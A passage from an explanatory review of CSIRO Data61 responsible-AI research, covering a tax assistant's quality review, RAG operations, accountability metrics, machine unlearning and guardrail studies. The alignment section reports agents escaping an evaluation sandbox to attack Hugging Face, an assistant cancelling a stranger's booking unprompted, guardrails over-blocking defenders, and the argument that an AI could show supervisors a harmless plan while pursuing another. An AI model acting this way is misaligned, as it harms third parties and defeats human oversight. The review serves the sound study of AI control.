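They tried the method on Luna, an assistant for Australian tax professionals that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With Luna's team they chose seven qualities:

| Quality | Target | Design before the review | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% accurate answers and 95% correct references | Each tax ruling's whole web page stored as one unit, which could blur searches | Store each question separately and re-rank the search results |
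| Adaptability | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update | No support | A memory for feedback |
| Efficiency | Under one second for a question answered before | No support | Reuse old answers after checking them against current law |
| Transparency | 95% of users understand the explanation | Reasoning already included | List all legal sources and the model version |
| Observability | Log every query, response and piece of feedback | No support | A logging layer across all components |
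| Contestability | Resolve every challenge within 48 hours | Users could score and comment on answers | Track how each challenge is resolved |
| Privacy | Filter 99% of sensitive data | A filter on users' prompts only | Guardrails on all components |

The privacy finding is probably the most useful, because sensitive data can also turn up in documents the agent retrieves or answers it writes. The review also made trade-offs explicit. The team decided against generating several prompts per question because of the extra model queries, but accepted the overhead of re-ranking to improve accuracy.

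The percentages are targets, and Lu and colleagues did not report whether the revised Luna met them. They also did not compare their method with the older one, or with an experienced architect using neither. Two of the nine authors worked for Luna's maker, Empathetic AI. The team left out safety, security, fairness and availability, four of the eleven qualities, as less relevant. Leaving out security is hard to understand because Luna handles clients' financial details.

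*RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) covers the management of retrieval-augmented generation systems after release. In these systems, the model stays the same while the documents it looks up keep changing. Existing tools mostly manage models and prompts, and the RAGOps framework manages the documents as well. New data go through checks for quality, completeness, age, contradictions and duplicates before they reach the search index. The team then tests each module, each larger component and the whole system.

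The tests can go out of date as users start asking about other things. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing live questions with the test questions and expanding the tests if, for example, fewer than 85% of live questions are similar enough. They describe two uses: a local start-up's tax assistant, whose design closely matches Luna's, and Magda Copilot, which helps scientists search for data. For example, scientists can search for data on enzymes that might break down the plastic PET. The scientists then test the candidates in experiments.

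### Trusting the model or the system

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the research on it tries to make the model itself trustworthy. For example, Carlsmith's (2025) *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* addresses the technical problem of giving AI systems motives that people can rely on. The Data61 group takes a different approach, which Liming Zhu described in the abstract of a UTS seminar, *Responsible AI Engineering*, as working on measurement, design patterns and whole systems "without necessarily perfecting the underlying AI models".

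Zhu applied this to alignment in CSIRO's *The decades‑old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (August 2026). The article describes several recent incidents. In an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the solutions. In Australia, an AI personal assistant that had been booking gym classes cancelled a stranger's reservation, without being told to, to move its user up a waitlist.

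Zhu argued that more rules would help only to a limited extent, because people cannot predict every route a capable agent might find and because applying a rule requires understanding the context. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, the models' guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they blocked the requests.

One response is to have a second AI inspect an agent's plans. Zhu cited Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own and would estimate the consequences of a proposed action. A problem such as an agent cancelling someone else's booking is hard to foresee but easy to spot once the agent has proposed a plan. The supervisor can also be wrong, so alignment cannot depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy. Zhu wrote that CSIRO wants to combine AI supervisors with software rules, security controls,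 monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. Organisations and countries may also need to control their own AI supervisors rather than leave that to an overseas provider.

All of this works best when the agent's plan truthfully describes what it will do. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI can go far beyond human ability and that such a system would very likely pursue the wrong goals. If that is right, the system might present a harmless plan and carry out a different one, or persuade the people whose approval it needs. Extra layers would add little if the same deception got past all of them, just as extra voters add little when they make the same mistakes.

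Zhu's article does not address this case directly, but its proposal to compare different kinds of evidence comes closest. A system that can mislead a supervising AI may still leave traces in a network log, and if everyone is fooled, a reversible action limits the damage. This is sensible, but it assumes that at least one layer is beyond the model's reach, and the agents in the OpenAI evaluation got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them.

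Even without deception, AI supervision has mixed results. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails that predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. They gave four models digital office work and simulated household tasks. When the guardrail could block actions, all four models scored between 3 and 10 points higher on following safety rules in the digital tasks. However, three completed less of their work, and the agents used about six times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. In the household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell for the other three, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial.

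When the guardrail could only advise, the digital safety scores fell for two models and rose slightly for the other two. This supports Zhu's view that a supervisor needs other controls around it, including the power to stop an action. But Zhao and colleagues found that safety gains could persist after they corrupted the guardrail's predictions. The agents evidently did not always respond to what the guardrail predicted, so a better predictor might not make them safer.

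Xu does not appear to have published her own view on alignment or extreme risk. RAGOps, on which she is first author, discusses responsible and safe AI, covering regulation, standards, ethics principles and design patterns. It uses "user alignment" to mean keeping outputs consistent with users' expectations and the product's purpose, with brand consistency as the example. Zhu's article refers to "my colleagues and I" at CSIRO but does not name Xu, so its argument can't be assumed to be hers.

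## How does the group measure accountability and risk, and do the patterns work?

Safeguards are of little use unless an organisation has put them in place and somebody is responsible for running them. To check this, Xu's colleagues at Data61 built a catalogue of accountability metrics and a bank of questions about risk. Xu is not an author of either. Her joint work in this area concerns people's rights over their data, where one ethics principle can interfere with another.

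### Accountability in eleven metrics

In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) divide accountability into three parts: responsibility (who answers to whom), auditability (evidence of what they did) and redressability (a remedy when something goes wrong). They derived eleven "process metrics" from 40 academic works and 24 items of grey literature. Each metric records whether an organisation has a particular process. They also list the laws, standards and tools that support each process, and the documents or system features it should produce.

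| Part | Process metrics | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Roles and responsibilities, governance committee, risk tolerance, training, capability assessment | Contracts, position descriptions, policies, certificates |
| Auditability | Data provenance, model provenance, system provenance and logging, auditing | Version records, logs, audit reports |
| Redressability | Incident reporting and response, built-in redundancy | Incident records, reporting functions, backup components |

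For "roles and responsibilities", an assessor checks whether the organisation has assigned people to five kinds of work:

- Design and development, from planning and data collection to testing.
- Deployment and maintenance, including monitoring, repairs and upgrades.
- Procurement, which means checking that a bought system is legal, secure and consistent with the organisation's values.
- Governance, including policy, compliance and audits.
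- AI sold as a service, where provider and customer need to agree on usage, data and liability.

The answers should appear in procedure manuals, contracts, position descriptions, recruitment practices and staff development plans. Relevant standards and laws include the US government's AI risk framework and the EU's AI Act. This metric would have shown that accountability was unassigned in the crop-yield project.

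"Incident reporting and response" begins with channels that people can easily find and use, such as an online form or a hotline. The organisation then needs a set procedure for assessing a report, grading its severity, investigating, planning and carrying out a response, and tracking progress. Developers also have to use the reports to improve the system. As evidence, an assessor would look for a way to report problems from within the system and a record of each incident, with the actions taken, their timing and the people responsible. Incident management software can help with these tasks.

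Most of the metrics are scored yes or no, so a company that never answers its hotline could get the same score as one that investigates every call. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring misses much of the complexity. When they published, they planned to develop more detailed scores and were still testing the metrics with users.

The catalogue is weakest on redress. Built-in redundancy, such as the two chips in Tesla's Autopilot that must agree on a decision, keeps a system running when a component fails. This may prevent harm, but it doesn't help someone already harmed. That leaves incident reporting as the only metric directly about redress, and it does not require compensation, even though Xia and colleagues include compensation in their definition of redressability.

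### From a principle to a question to a pattern

The question bank covers all eight of Australia's principles. For *QB4AIRA*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) took 382 questions from five risk frameworks published by the EU, the US, Canada, New South Wales and Microsoft, and merged similar ones to leave 293. They sorted these into three levels. Under transparency, an executive might ask whether all users can understand the system's output, a manager whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer whether the team tried the simplest suitable model.

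The first version did not link questions to patterns. The revised version, which Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) describe in *Responsible AI Question Bank*, has 245 questions, including new ones from the EU's AI Act and the ISO standard for managing AI. It connects thirteen questions to five safeguards in the group's reference architecture for agents. These are some of the links:

| Question about the agent | Safeguard |
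|---|---|
| Does it assess and treat risks continuously? | Continuous risk assessor |
| Does it record all its recommendations and decisions? | Black box recorder |
| Can all users understand what it produces? | Explainer |
| Does it control hostile inputs and harmful outputs? | Guardrail |
| Does it check where its components come from? | Registry for the AI bill of materials |

A team can therefore start with the principle of transparency, find that users do not understand the agent, and add an explainer. Lee and colleagues instead started with the safeguards and looked for questions that fitted them. None of the five safeguards lets people appeal a decision, and the bank has only four questions on contestability, compared with 57 on accountability.

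The group tried the first version on eight early-stage projects at an Australian national research organisation, in interviews of about an hour and a half. Some questions raised new issues. The leader of a drug-discovery project, for example, had not considered who owned chemical formulas stored in university repositories. Accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because teams had not documented who was responsible for what. Contestability was rated low risk, but this may only be because the projects did not yet have many users who could object.

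Participants found some questions irrelevant to their stage of work and sometimes thought there were too many, so Lee and colleagues assigned each question to a stage of development. They did not compare the question bank with another checklist or with an experienced assessor working without one. The trial therefore shows that the questions can uncover risks, but not that they do this better than those alternatives.

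A long list of yes-or-no questions can also replace judgement. Lee and colleagues call this danger a "checkbox mentality" and try to avoid it by asking for evidence and attaching a measure to each question. They tried this in a framework for investors, developed with input from 28 companies. One question is whether a company has defined its AI roles, and the measure is the percentage it has defined. Another measure is the number of AI incidents the company has reported to outsiders. That number still takes judgement to interpret, since a low one could come from a safe company or a secretive one. The question bank is so large that the group had not extended its guidance on judging answers to every question.

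### Can a model forget people and stay fair?

The crop-yield team did not immediately update its model after farmers withdrew their data. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, with Xu as a co-author, tested what happens to fairness when a team does update its model. They compared three methods:

- Full retraining deletes the records and trains the model again from scratch.
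- SISA divides the data into "shards", trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote. Each model can also learn from its shard in smaller slices, with a saved copy at each step. To forget a record, SISA retrains only the affected model, starting from the last copy that had not seen it.
- AmnesiacML stores the change that each batch of data makes to the model's parameters, then subtracts the changes from any batch that contained a deleted record. This is quick, but does not guarantee complete forgetting.

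With five shards, SISA can save a lot of retraining. The largest dataset had about 39,000 training records, so removing one person means retraining on at most about 7,800.

The experiment used a simple neural network with one hidden layer and three public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Characteristics examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Whether someone earns over US$50,000 a year | Sex, race |
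| Bank | 45,211 | Whether a client takes out a term deposit | Age |
| COMPAS | 7,215 | Whether a defendant reoffends | Sex, race |

One of its four fairness measures was disparate impact:

disparate impact = share of the disadvantaged group with a favourable prediction ÷ share of the advantaged group with one

A value of 1 means equal shares. For example, if a model predicts a high income for 10% of women and 25% of men, the value is 0.4, which is 0.6 away from equality.

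Before any deletions, SISA had no consistent effect on fairness, but it reduced accuracy on Adult and Bank by less than 10%. Zhang and colleagues then deleted 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training records at random. Again they found no clear effect on fairness, and full retraining gave better predictions than either shortcut.

In the last test, they deleted half the records of either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group for each of five pairs of dataset and characteristic, which gave ten cases. In nine of them, SISA came closest to equal disparate impact when it placed the people most likely to request deletion in the same shards. Deletion changed accuracy and a related performance score by less than 5%.

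So forgetting did not generally make these models less fair, and SISA's clearer drawback was lower accuracy. But the best result assumed that developers knew in advance which group would ask for deletion. To use this method, a company might have to sort its customers by sex or race, which raises another privacy problem. The researchers also chose an extreme case, losing half of one group, to make any effect easier to see.

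Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fair Machine Unlearning* that most of the efficient methods of forgetting do not work with popular techniques for making models fairer, and they designed one that does. Xu and several colleagues from the earlier experiment later cited it, alongside a study by Koch and Soll, for the claim that SISA's speed may come with a loss of fairness. This is odd, because the experiment had mostly found SISA to be fairer.

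### Why language models find it hard to forget

That later paper, *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023), compares language models with search engines. The EU's Court of Justice established the right to be forgotten in 2014, in a case brought by a man who had found an old newspaper notice by searching his own name on Google. Google handled about 3.2 million requests in the next five years. It can meet a request by removing a link from its index, but a language model has no equivalent entry to remove.

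People have to find out what a model has learned about them, and prompting it reveals only some of this. Deleting their details from the training data does not change a model that has already been trained on them. Retraining takes too long, because organisations usually have about a month to respond, and Meta trained its LLaMA model between December 2022 and February 2023. A model can also generate a false claim about someone that is not in the training data, so there is nothing to delete.

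Zhang and colleagues also tried a guardrail by giving ChatGPT a list of approved deletion requests, including one about the relationship between two people, and asking whether the two had met. ChatGPT refused to answer, explaining that it had an approved request to remove information about their relationship. This revealed that there was information to hide. The data also remain in the model, and a user may be able to extract them with prompts that bypass the guardrail, so a company that relies on a guardrail alone may still be breaking the law.

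Methods of forgetting were not yet ready for use in large models either, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025). To use them, companies would have to redesign the whole process of building a model rather than add them to existing systems.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, which Xu also co-authored, therefore want developers to deal with these rights from the moment they collect data. They call for research in four directions:

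1. Tracking consent through the whole life of the data. The group's earlier "consent tagging" lets people attach cryptographic tags to what they post online, but it does not help when someone else posts about them.
2. Forgetting methods designed together with ways to limit their side effects, such as lower accuracy or unfairness.
3. Guardrails at every stage, including checks on the training data as well as on the model's output.
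4. An AI bill of materials that records licences and encrypted information about consent.

They also identify a conflict between transparency and privacy. If a company publishes its training data, people can find out whether it has used their personal details or their books, but everyone else can see that data too. The paper does not settle how much access to allow, and it offers its four proposals as a research agenda without testing them.

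### What evidence is there that the patterns work?

For their main catalogue, Lu and colleagues reviewed sources that presented a solution or tool for responsible AI, whether or not anyone had tested it, so they did not choose the patterns by how well they worked. Some of the material came from companies, such as Microsoft, describing their own tools, which they have an interest in making sound useful. The search ended four months before ChatGPT came out. The later agent catalogue is also based on a literature review.

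The group's work on evaluation does not fill this gap. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Zhu, Lu and Zhenchang Xing (2024) apply the group's whole-system view to testing. They propose checking whether guardrails suit different models and settings, whether developers can adapt them, whether users can understand them and whether they meet standards. They deliberately leave out the guardrails' effectiveness, which matters more than any of these criteria.

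Researchers outside CSIRO have tested guardrails directly. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared products from several companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that stronger security often made a system less useful. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested, so their ranking of the products deserves more suspicion than their general finding about security and usefulness.

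A better design may reduce that trade-off. The guardrail in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) replaces an unsafe action with a safer one instead of blocking it. In simulated driving, online shopping and AI assistant tasks, it did better on both safety and task completion than guardrails that only flag and block. But developers can train it only if they have a simulator that reliably shows which actions cause harm, and for many tasks they do not. The predictive guardrails that Zhao and colleagues tested had much more mixed results. These studies suggest that the advice to "add a guardrail" is too general to be right or wrong, because the results depend so much on the design and the task.

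There is less evidence on the other patterns. The hospital experiment used evenly divided data, and neither the chatbot study nor the review of the tax agent Luna measured whether the finished systems improved. To show that the catalogue helps teams build safer systems, researchers would have to compare equally skilled teams with and without it, since even a good test of one component would not establish this.

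### A list without a theory

In *Agentic Design Patterns*, Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) criticise how the group builds its catalogues. They call the group's reference architecture and agent catalogue useful inventories, but argue that collecting features from existing systems can leave unexplained why the parts interact as they do. They also find many of the patterns too broad. For example, choosing a type of plan generator is a high-level decision, whereas the classic software patterns of the 1990s solve recurring problems in how components work together.

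This criticism has some merit. The agent catalogue's entry on voting omits the risk that reviewers will make the same mistake, which is a problem of how components interact. But collecting solutions from practice is a normal way to write patterns, and the classic patterns also came from existing software.

Dao and colleagues start instead from systems theory. They divide an agent into five subsystems (reasoning, perception, action, learning and communication with other agents) and derive twelve patterns from this structure. To show that the patterns are useful, they apply them on paper to ReAct, a well-known agent design. The Data61 group offers much the same kind of evidence. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), published four months later, organises patterns by cognitive function and by how execution steps connect. The field has not yet agreed on a theory that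 the Data61 catalogues could adopt.

### Voluntary standards and binding law

Government policy has shaped the group's tools from the start, including the question bank's headings and many of its questions. The investor framework is an example of the group influencing people who make decisions about companies. According to Lee and colleagues, more than 1,000 people downloaded the framework's report in the first week, and about 100 downloaded the toolkit. These numbers show interest, but they don't measure how many investors used the framework.

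The Australian Government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard in 2024. A company can use the question bank to prepare for a voluntary standard and decide for itself what to do about a bad answer. It has less discretion under binding law, as the group's attempt to apply the bank to the EU's AI Act shows.

Lee and colleagues identified 21 requirements for high-risk systems and matched them to questions in the bank. Each "yes" scores one point. A total of 21 means full compliance. A lower total counts as "partial compliance" if it reaches a threshold the user chooses, and as non-compliance otherwise.

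This is a reasonable way to find gaps, but a poor measure of whether a system is legal. With a threshold of 20 or less, a system that nobody can stop or override gets the same "partial compliance" rating as one whose owner only forgot to register it, provided each meets the other 20 requirements. A regulator would treat either as a breach and would probably consider the first far more serious. The formula also has no rule for questions that do not apply. The company gets no point for such a question, so it could never reach 21 unless someone adjusted the total.
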